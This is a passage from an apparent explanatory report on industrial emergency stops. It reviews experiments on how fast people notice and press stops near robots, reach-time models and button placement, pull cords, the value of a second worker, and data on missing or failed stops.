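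These experiments mostly measured how late people responded. Etherton's 1988 experiment, *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, also counted how often people failed to respond. Nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked with robots, pressed a button when the arm moved unexpectedly. Etherton varied the arm's speed, its contrast with the background and the penalty attached to a decision. This makes the experiment the most direct test of the signal detection part of the model, but the abstract gives no results. An earlier conference paper, *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), explains that misses matter because robot technicians have so much else to attend to that they may not notice the movement.

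### Sight, touch and hearing

The most detailed experiments are Japanese. In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) investigated whether older workers could safely work close to a machine that might start by itself. He compared three ways of noticing that a robot had started by measuring how long people took to press a button that stood in for the emergency stop.

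In the preliminary experiments, people sat next to a small industrial robot that started after a random delay. They watched it, rested a hand on its arm, or listened for its motor while it was out of sight. Each condition had ten trials.

| How people noticed the movement | Distance from the robot | Average response time | Trials missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 50 cm | 0.49 s | none reported |
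| Sight | 50 cm | 0.61 s | none reported |
| Sight | 100 cm | 0.62 s | none reported |
| Sight | 150 cm | 0.73 s | none reported |
| Hearing | 50 cm | 0.89 s | 30% |
| Hearing | 150 cm | 1.11 s | 50% |

The averages for hearing leave out the trials that people missed, so they make hearing look better than it was. The room was about as noisy as an office. Fukaya expects a factory robot to be louder but the noise around it to increase even more, and concludes that workers cannot rely on hearing.

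He ran the remaining preliminary tests with touch. The robot's speed made no significant difference, with averages of about 0.4 seconds at 1.6, 8.6 and 16.3 centimetres per second. This does not contradict the pilot by Helander and colleagues, since a faster movement may be easier to see but no easier to feel.

Moving a hand to the button added about 0.3 seconds to the response, and reading and a longer wait together added about 0.2. When people had nothing else to do and waited less than ten seconds, they responded in 0.39 seconds with a hand on the button and 0.72 seconds with the hand away from it. When they read a book and waited two to three minutes, the times rose to 0.61 and 0.92 seconds.

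Fukaya also reports that people who only monitored the robot responded clearly more slowly once the wait exceeded two minutes. Playing a computer game slowed responses to an average of 0.91 seconds even when the wait was under 20 seconds, although the game probably also kept people's hands off the button. Listening to an English-language tape had much less effect, with an average of 0.45 seconds.

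For the main experiment, Fukaya used a larger robot that could injure someone, so he seated people outside its range and had them reach out to touch the arm. Nine participants were 64 to 75 years old and four were 22 to 24. They held the stop button in one hand and did extra tasks that needed no hands, either reading numbers aloud from a screen or adding one to each digit before saying it.

| Condition | Average, older group | Average, younger group |
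|---|---|---|
| Sight, watching only | 0.26 s | 0.24 s |
| Sight, reading numbers aloud | 0.38 s | 0.31 s |
| Touch, reading numbers aloud | 0.30 s | 0.23 s |
| Touch, adding one to each digit | 0.44 s | 0.29 s |

People again reacted faster to touch than to sight, and more slowly when the task was harder. The older group was slower overall, but the difference was not significant when participants only had to monitor the robot. Reaction times varied much more among the older participants. Three of the nine were about as fast as the younger group, while the other six were significantly slower.

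Fukaya attributes the advantage of touch to its effect on attention. A worker concentrating on a task can easily overlook a movement at the edge of their vision, but cannot ignore a robot that pushes their hand. One participant said the robot's movement carried the body along with it. However, the worker has to touch the dangerous machine, although an outstretched arm keeps the rest of the body at a distance.

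He also mounted the stop button on the robot's arm, hoping that an unexpected movement would push the button against the worker's hand and stop the robot. The younger group responded slightly faster with this arrangement, but the robot's movement did not press the button. People's hands moved along with the arm, so they still had to notice the movement and press the button themselves. They also found it tiring to keep a hand in position.

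To judge whether the response times were short enough, Fukaya worked out a limit of 0.5 seconds in two ways. A robot moving at 1 metre per second reaches a person half a metre away in that time. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second while someone programs it travels 15 centimetres in that time, half the distance to a worker 30 centimetres away.

He then compared this limit with the average response time plus three standard deviations, which should cover almost everyone. For people who only watched the robot, this was 0.50 seconds in the older group and 0.49 in the younger. For people who did arithmetic while touching it, it was 0.86 seconds in the older group and 0.56 in the younger. Fukaya concludes that the younger group would more or less manage but that many of the older group would be in danger. If the times follow a bell curve, about a third of the older group's responses during arithmetic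 would be slower than 0.5 seconds, compared with about 1% of the younger group's.

These figures are optimistic. Fukaya did not test people who had to rely on sight while doing arithmetic, and they would probably have reacted more slowly still. The limit in the first calculation also leaves no time for the robot to brake. Some robots at the time could move at 6 metres per second and would cover half a metre in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone in either group to react in time.

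### Why factory workers are likely to be slower

All these experiments made it easy to respond quickly. The participants had a button ready, knew what it would look like when the robot did something wrong, and knew that this would happen soon. In the pilot by Helander and colleagues, there were only about six to nine safe movements for every dangerous one.

In a factory, a robot might make 100,000 safe movements for every dangerous one. By the threshold formula, this ratio alone would make the best threshold more than 10,000 times as high as in the pilot. Real workers would not adjust that far, but a worker who has seen the same movement thousands of times has good reason to assume the next one is normal.

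Long waits make this worse. Fukaya found no link between waiting time and response time in his main experiment, but the waits were short. He notes that people are known to be bad at waiting for a fault that may never come. In quality inspection, companies mix in defective products to keep inspectors alert.

Workers may also be looking the other way. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, in 1984. A die-casting operator had entered the robot's working area, perhaps to clean up scrap metal, and the rear of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The operator of the next machine could not see him and went to look only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. In this accident and the four Japanese robot deaths known at the time, the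 robot struck the victim from behind. Experiments in which people watch a robot cannot show how fast they would respond to one approaching from behind.

A surprised person may also freeze or dodge instead of pressing the stop. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), a paper on involuntary movements near robots, lists freezing among the reactions to unexpected robot motion. In *Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes* (2014), Hattori, Yamada and colleagues had a robot suddenly move a sharp tool toward people's eyes. How quickly people dodged depended on the starting distance but not on the work they were doing. This differs from the results of Fukaya and Beauchamp, perhaps because dodging an object coming at one's eyes takes less thought than operating a control.

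It is less clear whether using inexperienced volunteers makes the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, assumed that people without industrial experience would be about as quick as workers, because workers rarely press the emergency stop either. That is plausible for the hand movement, but experienced workers know better how the machine normally moves, which should help them recognise a dangerous movement. They also have more reason to trust the machine, which may make them slower to press.

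The laboratory averages of 0.25 to 0.7 seconds are best read as how quickly people can respond when they are ready and can see or feel the danger. They help identify cases where an emergency stop would be too slow. If a machine injures someone in 0.2 seconds, an emergency stop will not prevent the injury, since even prepared volunteers with the button in their hand needed longer on average. But if a machine takes two seconds to injure someone, the experiments do not show that a worker would press the button in time.

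### Reluctance to press

Even someone who has noticed the danger and has a hand on the button may hesitate. Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Somatic Safety*, while professional dancers improvised with robot arms of a type that companies use uncaged near people. For each robot, a team member watched the dancer and held an emergency stop button.

In one session, a dancer turned her back on the robot and crouched beneath it. The arm suddenly swung down and touched her back. The person with the emergency stop button was visibly distressed and held a hand over it, but did not press. They later described feeling uncomfortable and wondering, "should I make the decision to shut it down?" The dancer had taken the risk on purpose and called the moment one of her nicest with the robot.

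In signal detection terms, pressing the button would have been a false alarm, and it would have ended a good performance. The button holder decided correctly, but mainly by trusting the dancer's skill, and the same sight could have been the start of an accident. Benford and colleagues conclude that the people in charge of the buttons must be able to tell deliberate risks from unintended ones, which requires knowing both the dancers and the robots well.

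On another occasion, someone had by mistake played a movement recorded on one robot on the other. A dancer was leaning back on cushions when the arm began to move strangely. Benford and colleagues give the following times from the video:

- After 12 seconds, the button operator shifted her gaze to follow the end of the arm.
- After 20 seconds, the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at her, and the person at the computer made a worried noise and stood up.
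- After 27 seconds, the arm changed direction and moved quickly toward the dancer's legs.
- After 29 seconds, with the arm close to the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the button.

The operator pressed the emergency stop about two seconds after the change of direction and about nine seconds after the first signs of unease in the room, so whether she responded quickly depends on when the danger began. Several people noticed that something was wrong, but nobody said so aloud before she pressed. A laboratory experiment avoids this ambiguity about timing because the researcher chooses exactly when the robot's fault begins.

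The operator said "sorry" after pressing. She later said she had worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer was having a great time, and that for a moment she thought she hadn't pressed the button properly. One participant said that different people would have different stopping points.

The researchers picked these two incidents from a much larger set of recordings, so the incidents do not show how often people hesitate. A dance studio also differs from a factory, where people are not supposed to take risks for artistic effect. But the button holders hesitated even though they had no other task and no pressure to keep up production. In a factory, a needless stop can spoil a batch or annoy a supervisor, which would give people more reason to hesitate.

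### Newer measurements

Little recent research seems to repeat the older experiments with modern robots. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 experimental studies of how people perform around robots. *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction* (Di Vincenzo, Digo and colleagues, 2026) found 32 papers on sudden movements by people or robots, 13 of them about industrial robot arms, and still describes "a clear gap" in the research. Much of the newer work measures how people feel. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), for example, 56 people working with a robot in virtual reality reported more surprise and fear when it moved faster.

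*Mirror Eyes* (2025) comes closer to measuring the time to stop. In it, 33 people watched a robot carry out a task and told it to stop when it made a mistake. When the mistake came in the first step, they spoke up after an average of 5.1 seconds, with a range of 2.4 to 12.7 seconds. The clock apparently started when the robot began its routine, so these times include a period before anything had gone wrong and are not comparable with Fukaya's. The wide range is still informative, because people had to work out what the robot was trying to do before they could tell that it was wrong. They did this somewhat sooner with one design of robot eyes than another.

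People who supervise robots may also wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants watched a robot explore an area and could step in when it had trouble. Novices looked for clear signs such as the robot stopping, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible when it only causes a delay, but the same habit would be dangerous next to a machine that can crush someone.

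Driving research has better data on how much response times vary, though braking is a more familiar action than pressing an emergency stop. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten drivers took an average of 0.76 seconds to start braking after the brake lights of the car ahead came on. The slowest response took 1.49 seconds. As in Sugimoto's experiment, a safety margin based on the average would have been too small for many of the responses.

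Experience with failures seems to help. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* compared two groups of drivers when an automated system failed on their fifth drive. Those who had already encountered the system's limits reacted faster than those who had not, but 15 of the 23 drivers in the faster group still stepped in only after passing the speed limit sign that the system had failed to handle. This suggests that factories could stage occasional faults that require workers to stop the machine, much as inspection departments slip in defective products. Benford and colleagues also recommend practising with the button beforehand, so that people know what a proper press feels like.

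## Reaching the stop, and who is there to press it

After deciding to stop a machine, a person still has to get a hand, a foot or another part of the body to the control. This takes a fraction of a second if the control is within reach. If it is not, the person may need several seconds or may never get there.

### Fitts' law

The usual formula for reach time comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who published it in 1954. Fitts' law relates the time that a quick, aimed movement takes to the distance and the size of the target. Helander and colleagues apply this version to emergency stops:

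**reach time = k × log₂(D ÷ S + 0.5)**

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and k is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. The logarithm is the number of doublings from 1, so log₂ 4 is 2 and log₂ 16 is 4.

Suppose the button is 4 centimetres wide and k is 0.1 seconds. If the button is at hand, 14 centimetres away, the expression in brackets equals 4 and the reach time is 0.2 seconds. If the button is across the workstation, 62 centimetres away, the expression equals 16 and the reach time is 0.4 seconds. Increasing the distance more than fourfold therefore only doubles the reach time.

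Fitts' own measurements suggest that k belongs near the top of its range. *Fitts' Law* (MacKenzie, 2018) summarises the experiment, in which 16 people tapped back and forth between two plates as fast as they could. When the plates were one inch wide, movements took an average of 0.26 seconds over 4 inches and 0.48 seconds over 16 inches. With k at 0.12, the formula gives 0.26 and 0.49 seconds.

The law describes people who try to be both fast and accurate, and MacKenzie explains that it assumes they miss the target about 4% of the time. Someone who rushes more will reach the button sooner but miss it more often, and a second attempt can easily take more time than rushing saved.

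The formula fails at very short distances. For a hand 1 centimetre from the 4-centimetre button, it gives a reach time slightly below zero. Replacing the 0.5 with 1 fixes this and makes little difference at longer distances.

The errors at long distances matter more. For a button 3 metres away, the formula gives 0.6 seconds, but the person has to walk to reach it, which takes about two seconds at a normal pace and longer if something is in the way. The formula also assumes that the hand is free to move. If the worker's sleeve is caught in the machine, the worker may not be able to reach a button even 62 centimetres away.

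### Where to put the button

A teach pendant puts the stop button very close to the hand. Collins measured how much the button's position on the pendant still matters. At the time, manufacturers mounted it on the front, the sides or the top, and the draft American standard for pendants specified neither a position nor a minimum size.

Twelve men aged 21 to 30 stood behind a barrier and watched a robot repeat a task. Collins told them that the robot was newly installed and often malfunctioned. Each man held the pendant in his left hand and kept three fingers on a touch pad. When the robot moved erratically, he took his fingers off the pad and pressed the stop. The timer started only when his fingers left the pad, so the results do not include the time he took to notice the movement and decide to press.

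Collins tested two button sizes in ten positions. After 20 practice stops, each man pressed each size three times in every position. The table gives the range of average reach times for the positions on each surface.

| Surface of the pendant | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.120–0.138 s | 0.110–0.121 s |
| Right side | 0.144–0.147 s | 0.138–0.142 s |
| Left side | 0.164–0.169 s | 0.147–0.158 s |
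| Top | 0.163–0.167 s | 0.156–0.163 s |

Buttons on the front were the fastest to press, probably because the hand could move in one direction, while reaching the sides or top required a change of direction. The exact position on a given surface made no significant difference. Collins recommends putting the stop on the same surface as the other keys and making it wider than half an inch.

These recommendations are sensible, but the gains are small. The slowest and fastest combinations differ by 0.059 seconds, and a robot moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in that time. Fukaya's volunteers lost about 0.3 seconds, or 7 to 8 centimetres at the same speed, because they did not have a hand on the button when the robot moved.

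The larger button saved only about 0.01 seconds on average, whereas Fitts' law predicts a saving of at least 0.06 seconds even for a hand 5 centimetres away. Perhaps the men didn't need to aim precisely, because the buttons stood well above the surface of the pendant and a rough slap was enough to press them.

Button design can also affect whether a press succeeds. In tests of push buttons commonly found on machinery, people pressed an unguarded button faster than a guarded one, with fewer failed activations. A mushroom button three inches across did better than an unguarded button of seven-eighths of an inch, and a different surface on the mushroom head could further reduce misses in adverse conditions. A guard prevents needless stops from accidental presses, but it also makes failed presses more likely.

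An emergency stop near a robot may be much further away than one on a pendant. In a paper in the proceedings of the *8th International Conference Safety of Industrial Automated Systems* (2015), published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), Ikeda, Saito and Suzuki point out that the standards are vague about where the stop should be. The general standards call for a stop that people can see and operate easily, and one of them adds a minimum height of 0.6 metres above the floor. A guideline for semiconductor equipment requires the stop to be within 3 metres of the working position, which could mean two seconds of walking.

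In a preliminary test, five men pressed an emergency stop when a lamp 1.5 metres in front of them lit up. The lamp stood in for an unexpected robot movement. The researchers filmed each man's arm and varied the button's height, distance and tilt, adjusting the height and distance to his build.

In one example, the man took 0.71 seconds to press a shoulder-height button at full arm's length and 0.44 seconds when he stood half a metre closer. These times include noticing the lamp, which is easier than recognising a robot fault. The 0.27-second difference is more than four times the largest difference on Collins's pendant.

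The men also tended to be faster when the hand could move in a straight line, which fits Collins's explanation. A button tilted at 45 degrees to the floor was quickest in over 80% of trials when nothing else changed, but the advantage was no longer clear when other conditions also varied. A trial with one man suggested that low buttons take longer, perhaps because he had to look further away from the lamp.

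The test measured only speed, although Ikeda and colleagues stress that a stop must also be reliable. Someone may reach quickly but miss the button or fail to push it all the way in. In a follow-up paper, *Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device*, Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2016) describe speed and reliability as conflicting aims, which is consistent with Fitts' law. The position that allows the fastest press may therefore not be the most reliable.

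In most factories, a clear path to the stop matters more than hundredths of a second. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, in *非常停止機能* ("emergency stop function"), advises placing a stop near every operator's position, where anyone can press it immediately in any situation. It also advises checking that pallets and other objects won't block access during normal production. A stop that was easy to reach during a safety inspection may later be blocked by stacked materials.

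### What a trapped worker can reach

An Italian court case shows how much being caught in a machine can limit a person's reach. Durante (2019), in *Tools and Biomechanical Modeling Use in Legal Disputes*, describes an accident in a filament factory where two motorised rollers caught a woman's right forearm. Two devices could stop the rollers: a hinged guide at the rollers and a set of thread-guiding plates about 75 centimetres away. The court's expert held the worker largely responsible because she had not moved the hinged guide promptly.

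The worker's consultant built a three-dimensional computer model of the production line. He added a mannequin of her height, 1.6 metres, with standard body proportions, and placed its right forearm between the rollers. In that position, the trapped arm blocked the hinged guide and held it close to the lower roller, so she could not have raised the guide.

She could not have reached the plates either. They were 1.1 metres from her left shoulder and her free left arm was 0.705 metres long, so they were about 40 centimetres beyond her fingertips. Someone standing freely could have leaned over or taken a step, but her trapped elbow kept her right shoulder and trunk almost still. According to Durante, the court based its decision on this kind of evidence.

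Both devices were production controls, and the worker had no duty to treat them as emergency stops. But a red emergency button in the same place would have been just as far from her. Whether she could reach a control depended on its distance from her free shoulder while the rollers held her other arm, even though a control 75 centimetres from the rollers looks close on a floor plan. A designer could check the distance from the shoulder in advance for every place where a machine can catch someone.

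The model shows only what the worker could reach, not how much time she had. Even a stop within reach could only have limited the injury, because the rollers had already caught her arm.

The stop was out of reach in 4 of the 100 accidents in the Dutch sample. Although the counts are incomplete, this suggests that moving existing stops closer would prevent only a small share of serious injuries.

### Pull cords and trip bars

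A pull cord solves much of the reach problem on a long machine. If a conveyor has a stop button every 6 metres, a worker halfway between two buttons is 3 metres from each and can't reach either if the belt has caught a hand. A cord along the whole conveyor is equally close at every point. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, one wire rope can replace several to dozens of push buttons.

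The cord is also an easier target than a button, because someone can grab it anywhere along its length and only has to aim up or down. Colleagues further down the line can pull it too, without running to the scene.

A pull cord along one side of a conveyor may be out of reach for someone on the other side, or for someone the belt is dragging away from it. The worker needs a free hand and enough strength to pull, and any slack in the cord increases the distance the hand must travel. A perfectly placed cord shortens only the time needed to reach it, so it does not help if the injury happens before the worker notices the danger.

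A trip bar at body height can work without a free hand, because a worker who is pulled toward the rollers pushes against the bar and stops the machine. This removes most of the time the worker would otherwise need to notice the danger, decide to act and reach for a stop.

A bar's position determines whether it prevents contact with the rollers or only limits the injury. Someone working with outstretched arms may have a hand in the rollers before their body touches the bar. If the bar is closer to the worker, they touch it earlier but also lean on it more often during normal work.

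A bar's sensitivity involves a similar compromise, as a death in Quebec shows. In a second paper in the DGUV proceedings, Chinniah describes how a printing press operator pushed a safety bar to stop the press and then reached into the danger zone. The press kept running and killed him. Someone had replaced the bar's spring with a stiffer one because the press's own acceleration kept setting off the bar and interrupting production. The operator did not know about the change and did not push hard enough.

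He was using the bar for a routine stop, but the stiffer spring would have been at least as dangerous in an emergency, because a worker being pulled off balance by a machine can't choose how hard to press.

### When someone else has to press

If the person in danger can't reach a stop, a colleague has to notice the accident and press one for them. The time inequality still applies, but each step usually takes longer. The conveyor described at the beginning carries a gloved hand into a roller in two seconds. A colleague six metres away might need one second to hear and understand the shout and four seconds to walk to the button, and the belt takes another second to stop. The belt would stop after six seconds, four seconds too late to prevent contact.

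If a pull cord ran past the colleague, they might reach it in half a second. The belt would then stop after 2.5 seconds. This would be too late to prevent contact, but the belt would pull the arm in for half a second instead of four. These figures are invented, but they show why a colleague is more likely to limit an injury than to prevent it.

A colleague who is already watching can stop the machine sooner. Fukaya writes that work inside a robot's range calls for safety measures such as a team of two, with one person as the watcher. The watcher can keep a hand on the stop and look at the robot while the other person works. The watcher doesn't have to walk to the stop and is less distracted, though long waits slow watchers' reactions too.

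Having other people in the building is not enough. In the 1984 American robot death, a colleague was working at the next machine but could not see the victim.

### Injuries on shrimp boats

The clearest figures on how much a second person matters come from fishing. Lucas, Woodward and Lincoln (2013), in *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries Involving Fishing Vessel Winches*, analysed 35 injuries, eight of them fatal, from deck winches on shrimp boats in the southern United States between 2000 and 2011. Crew members on these boats guide the winch cable by hand as it winds onto a drum.

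The table compares how likely an injury was to be fatal in different situations. Most of the non-fatal injuries happened at the cathead, a separate rotating part of the winch.

| Comparison | Risk of death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on the vessel, compared with not alone | 5.8 times as high | 2.1–15.9 |
| Alone on deck, compared with not alone | 4.0 times as high | 1.2–13.6 |
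| Injured by the drum, compared with the cathead | 7.5 times as high | 1.1–53.7 |

A ratio of 5.8 means that if, for example, 10% of the injured workers who had company on the vessel died, 58% of those who were alone did. The confidence intervals are wide because there were only eight deaths, and the true ratio for being alone on the vessel could be anywhere from just over 2 to almost 16. The intervals overlap too much to confirm that being alone on deck is less dangerous than being alone on the vessel, as one would expect because someone in the wheelhouse can still come to help.

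Many of the deaths were probably avoidable even after the winch caught the worker. Lucas and colleagues class the injuries of only two of the eight workers as unsurvivable. Two workers who were alone on their vessels suffocated when winch cables squeezed their chests. This kind of death usually takes minutes, so a companion might have had time to stop the winch and loosen the cable.

But the ratios don't isolate the value of an emergency stop, because a companion can free the victim, tie a tourniquet, give CPR, call for help and steer the boat to shore as well as stop the winch. Fifteen of the 35 workers lost a limb or part of one, and half of the accidents with a known location happened 9 miles or more from land, so first aid may have mattered as much as stopping the winch. Lucas and colleagues recommend training crews in both.

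People who fish alone may also have smaller boats or older equipment than those who fish with others, or use the drum differently. Thirty-five cases are too few to reliably separate these influences from the effect of being alone.

Missing reports could bias the ratios in either direction. Lucas and colleagues believe that many less severe injuries were never reported to the Coast Guard. The data probably omit cases in which a companion stopped the winch so quickly that the victim was only bruised, which would make the ratios understate how much a companion helps. But if people who fish alone are less likely to report the injuries they survive, the ratios would overstate the benefit of a companion.

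Despite these problems, the shrimp data, unlike most accident files, allow a comparison between injured people with and without help nearby. Comparing winches with and without an emergency stop would give better evidence about the stop itself. Lucas and colleagues call for new ways of stopping shrimp winches, similar to an emergency stop that safety engineers had already developed for purse-seine winches in Alaska.

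### Deaths of people working alone

Individual deaths can show what a second person would have had to do, but not how much having that person there reduces the risk. In December 2018, a coal conveyor killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old contract worker, at the Taean power station in South Korea. He had been in the job for three months (The Korea Times, *Save irregular workers*, 2018). He was inspecting the belt alone (Moon, *No More 'Second Kim Yong-gyun'... Regular Employment for Power Plant Equipment Workers*, 2020) when the accident happened at about 1 a.m. (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S. Korea*, 2025).

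The death became a national symbol of the dangers of working alone, but it is not clear that a colleague at the emergency stop could have saved him. The British magazine Hazards reports that the belt ran at 5 metres per second. At that speed it travels a metre in 0.2 seconds, less time than most volunteers in the robot experiments needed to press a button they were already holding. If the belt pulled him in at near full speed, a colleague could have done little after it caught him.

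A colleague could still have helped by warning Kim or stopping the belt before he got too close. A guard that kept him away from the moving parts would have been more reliable.

On 2 June 2025, another contract worker died at the same power station, this time in a lathe. Witnesses said he had been doing an inspection alone, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. South Korea had tightened its safety laws after the 2018 death, including penalties for serious accidents, The Asia Business Daily reports. Government inspectors still found 1,084 safety violations at the station after the lathe accident, compared with 1,029 in 2018. Rotating shafts and other dangerous parts had no covers in several workplaces, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

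A lathe can wind in a sleeve within a fraction of a second, so a colleague might again have been too late to prevent the injury. But a lathe that keeps turning does further damage, and a trapped worker may be unable to reach its controls. How much a colleague could have limited the injury depends on how, and how quickly, the lathe caught the victim, which the first accounts of the accident do not establish.

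In a third South Korean case, in 2020, a worker at a cement plant in Samcheok died with his head caught in a conveyor that the plant had stopped for maintenance. The union said he had been working alone and it had repeatedly asked for teams of two, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deja Vu of the Late Kim Yong-gyun Accident'*. Investigators initially considered whether a fault had briefly started the belt or someone had made a mistake during a manual restart. Lockout could have kept the belt from moving in either case, while a colleague could have reacted only after it started.

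### When a second person adds to the danger

A second person can also cause an accident. Chinniah's paper in the DGUV proceedings reports that another worker's actions contributed to 23 of the 106 serious and fatal accidents he studied in Quebec. In 14 of these, a colleague started the machine without knowing that someone was in the danger zone. In 4 others, the colleague was helping with the task.

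The reports leave out cases where a colleague stopped the machine in time, so working in pairs is not necessarily more dangerous than working alone. But they show that a colleague needs to know where the other person is and what they are doing, particularly before starting anything.

In one of the 23 accidents, someone had halted the machine with the emergency stop, and a colleague then reset the stop without realising that this would restart the machine. The ISO standard does not allow resetting a stop to restart the machine. Machine Design's *Designing E-Stop Switches* adds that someone must release every pressed stop before the machine can run. Japan's labour ministry also requires that people can release a stop only where it was triggered, which gives the person releasing it a chance to see who pressed it and why.

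## Whether the stop is fitted and works

Reaching the emergency stop in time helps only if the stop works. Factory inspections show roughly how often machines lack safety equipment, and accident studies show some of the consequences. Neither gives a reliable figure for emergency stops alone, because inspectors and researchers usually group them with other controls.

### Inspections of American workshops

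The most useful inspection figures come from a program in small American metalworking businesses. *National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2015) describes the state of the machines when the program began. Safety consultants from two insurance companies inspected 2,632 machines in 221 businesses, usually 12 randomly chosen machines in each. They answered 25 to 35 yes-or-no questions about each machine, with a yes only if a safeguard was in place, gave enough protection and met the relevant standards.

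On average, the businesses met 83% of the requirements for "operational controls and emergency stops". Because this score also covers other controls, it doesn't show how many machines had a working emergency stop. If the checklist had six questions on controls, one of them about the emergency stop, a business would score 83% whether all its machines lacked only an emergency stop or all had one but lacked, say, a cover over the start button.

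Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2016), in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, report changes in the 160 businesses that completed the programme. Each business received a report on its machines, help planning improvements, and further visits or calls from a consultant. The table shows the average share of requirements that the businesses met.

| Requirements | Before | One year later |
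|---|---|---|
| Operating controls and emergency stops | 83% | 84% |
| Safeguards where the tool meets the workpiece | 67% | 72% |
| Power switches that workers can lock off | 88% | 92% |
| Lockout procedures | 8% | 33% |

The one-point rise for controls and emergency stops could be due to chance (P = 0.0585). The other improvements are statistically significant, but the programme had no control group, so some of them might have happened without it. Owners chose what to work on, and the consultants mainly encouraged them to improve guards and lockout and to set up safety committees. Writing a lockout procedure is also much cheaper than rewiring a machine.

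The programme grew out of a trial in 40 Minnesota metalworking businesses, where inspectors looked at emergency stops. An early description of the checklists by Parker, Munshi and Samant includes "operation of emergency controls", and the businesses' reports noted missing stops. Parker, Brosseau and colleagues (2009), in *A Randomized, Controlled Intervention of Machine Guarding and Related Safety Programs*, found that the average machine score, which covers all safeguards and gives more weight to the important ones, rose from about 63% to 68% in a year. The paper gives no separate figure for emergency stops, although the 2015 paper on the national programme mentions that the Minnesota machines often lacked them.

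Old machines are probably the worst equipped. In the national programme, machines up to 10 years old met 93% of the requirements for safety equipment of all kinds, while those at least 50 years old met 71%. Computer-controlled and screw machines also met 93%, compared with 62% for milling, drilling and boring machines. If emergency stops follow the same pattern, an average for all machines understates the problem on old drills.

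It is unclear how representative the participating businesses were. *Machine Guarding* (Parker, 2017), the programme's final report, found that participants insured by the larger company had 2.4 injury claims a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 5.3 for eligible businesses that did not join. This suggests that safer businesses joined, but the data left out non-participants with no claims, which makes non-participants look more dangerous than they were.

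Businesses with higher inspection scores did not have significantly fewer injuries. This is weak evidence against the safeguards' value, because 74% of the participants had no machine-related claims and Parker considers the data too limited to detect a difference. But it means nobody can convert an inspection score into a number of prevented injuries.

### The Polish study of control failures

Accident investigations can show whether a control failed when someone needed it. Dźwiarek's *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems* covers about 700 accidents in Poland between 1996 and 2002. Experts attributed 144 to the operation of a machine, and 54 of those to a control system that did not work properly.

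The table shows what was wrong in the 54 accidents. A safety function is anything the control system does to protect people, such as stopping the machine when someone opens a guard.

| Cause | Share of the 54 accidents |
|---|---|
| The machine had no suitable safety function | 58% |
| A component failed and the system could not cope with the failure | 26% |
| The software contained an error | 6% |
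| The equipment could not withstand its surroundings, such as disturbances in the power supply | 6% |
| The safety function did not cover every situation | 4% |

Dźwiarek mentions no accident in which the emergency stop failed. The functions most often missing were interlocks, which check whether a guard is closed, and protective stops, which detect a person in the danger zone.

Some of the 54 accidents may still have involved an emergency stop, since it is also a safety function. But the last four rows of the table cover only about 23 accidents. Even if faulty emergency stops caused all of them, which is very unlikely, that would be only 16% of the 144 machine accidents. This limit applies only to the causes the experts identified. If a badly designed guard caused an accident and the emergency stop then failed, the experts may have counted only the guard.

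Control failures led to an amputation or death in 22 of 54 accidents, compared with 7 of the 90 accidents involving other problems with the machines. Dźwiarek found that workers acted incorrectly in all the accidents he analysed, usually because the machine had suddenly done something unpredictable. A control failure can therefore create the need for an emergency stop and also make the worker less likely to press it in time.

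### Pressing the stop without effect

Most emergency stops work by interrupting an electrical circuit. While the machine runs, current flows through a pair of closed contacts behind the button, and pressing the button forces them apart. This makes many faults harmless. A broken wire, for example, also cuts the current and stops the machine, so someone will soon find the fault.

The dangerous faults are those that keep the circuit closed. Too much current can weld the contacts together, or vibration can loosen them from the back of the button, so the button moves but the contacts stay closed. The heavier switch that supplies the motor can also stick closed. Designers often install two of these switches in series, so either one can cut the power if the other sticks.

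A pull cord can fail even if its switch works. If the cord has stretched or come off a support, a pull may only take up the slack without tripping the switch. Some cord switches therefore also stop the machine when the cord loses tension.

Other stops work as wired but do not halt every dangerous part. A button may stop a conveyor while the machine feeding it continues to run. J. J. Keller (2025) cites a 2007 case in which OSHA penalised an employer because the operator's control station had no emergency stop that covered all the dangerous moving parts, such as belts, gears and cutting heads.

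OSHA's *Employee's hand punctured by malfunctioning press* describes the clearest case of a stop that failed when pressed. In 1991, a worker was reaching into a plastic-moulding press to remove material when the press began to close. She pushed the emergency stop, but the press kept closing. She then tried a mechanical safety stop, which did not work either, and the press closed on her left hand and wrist. Part of the mould went through her hand.

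She had noticed the danger and reached two different stops before the press injured her. OSHA does not explain why both failed. Two independent devices that each fail once in 100 attempts would fail together only once in 10,000, so a shared cause, such as poor maintenance, seems more likely than two separate failures.

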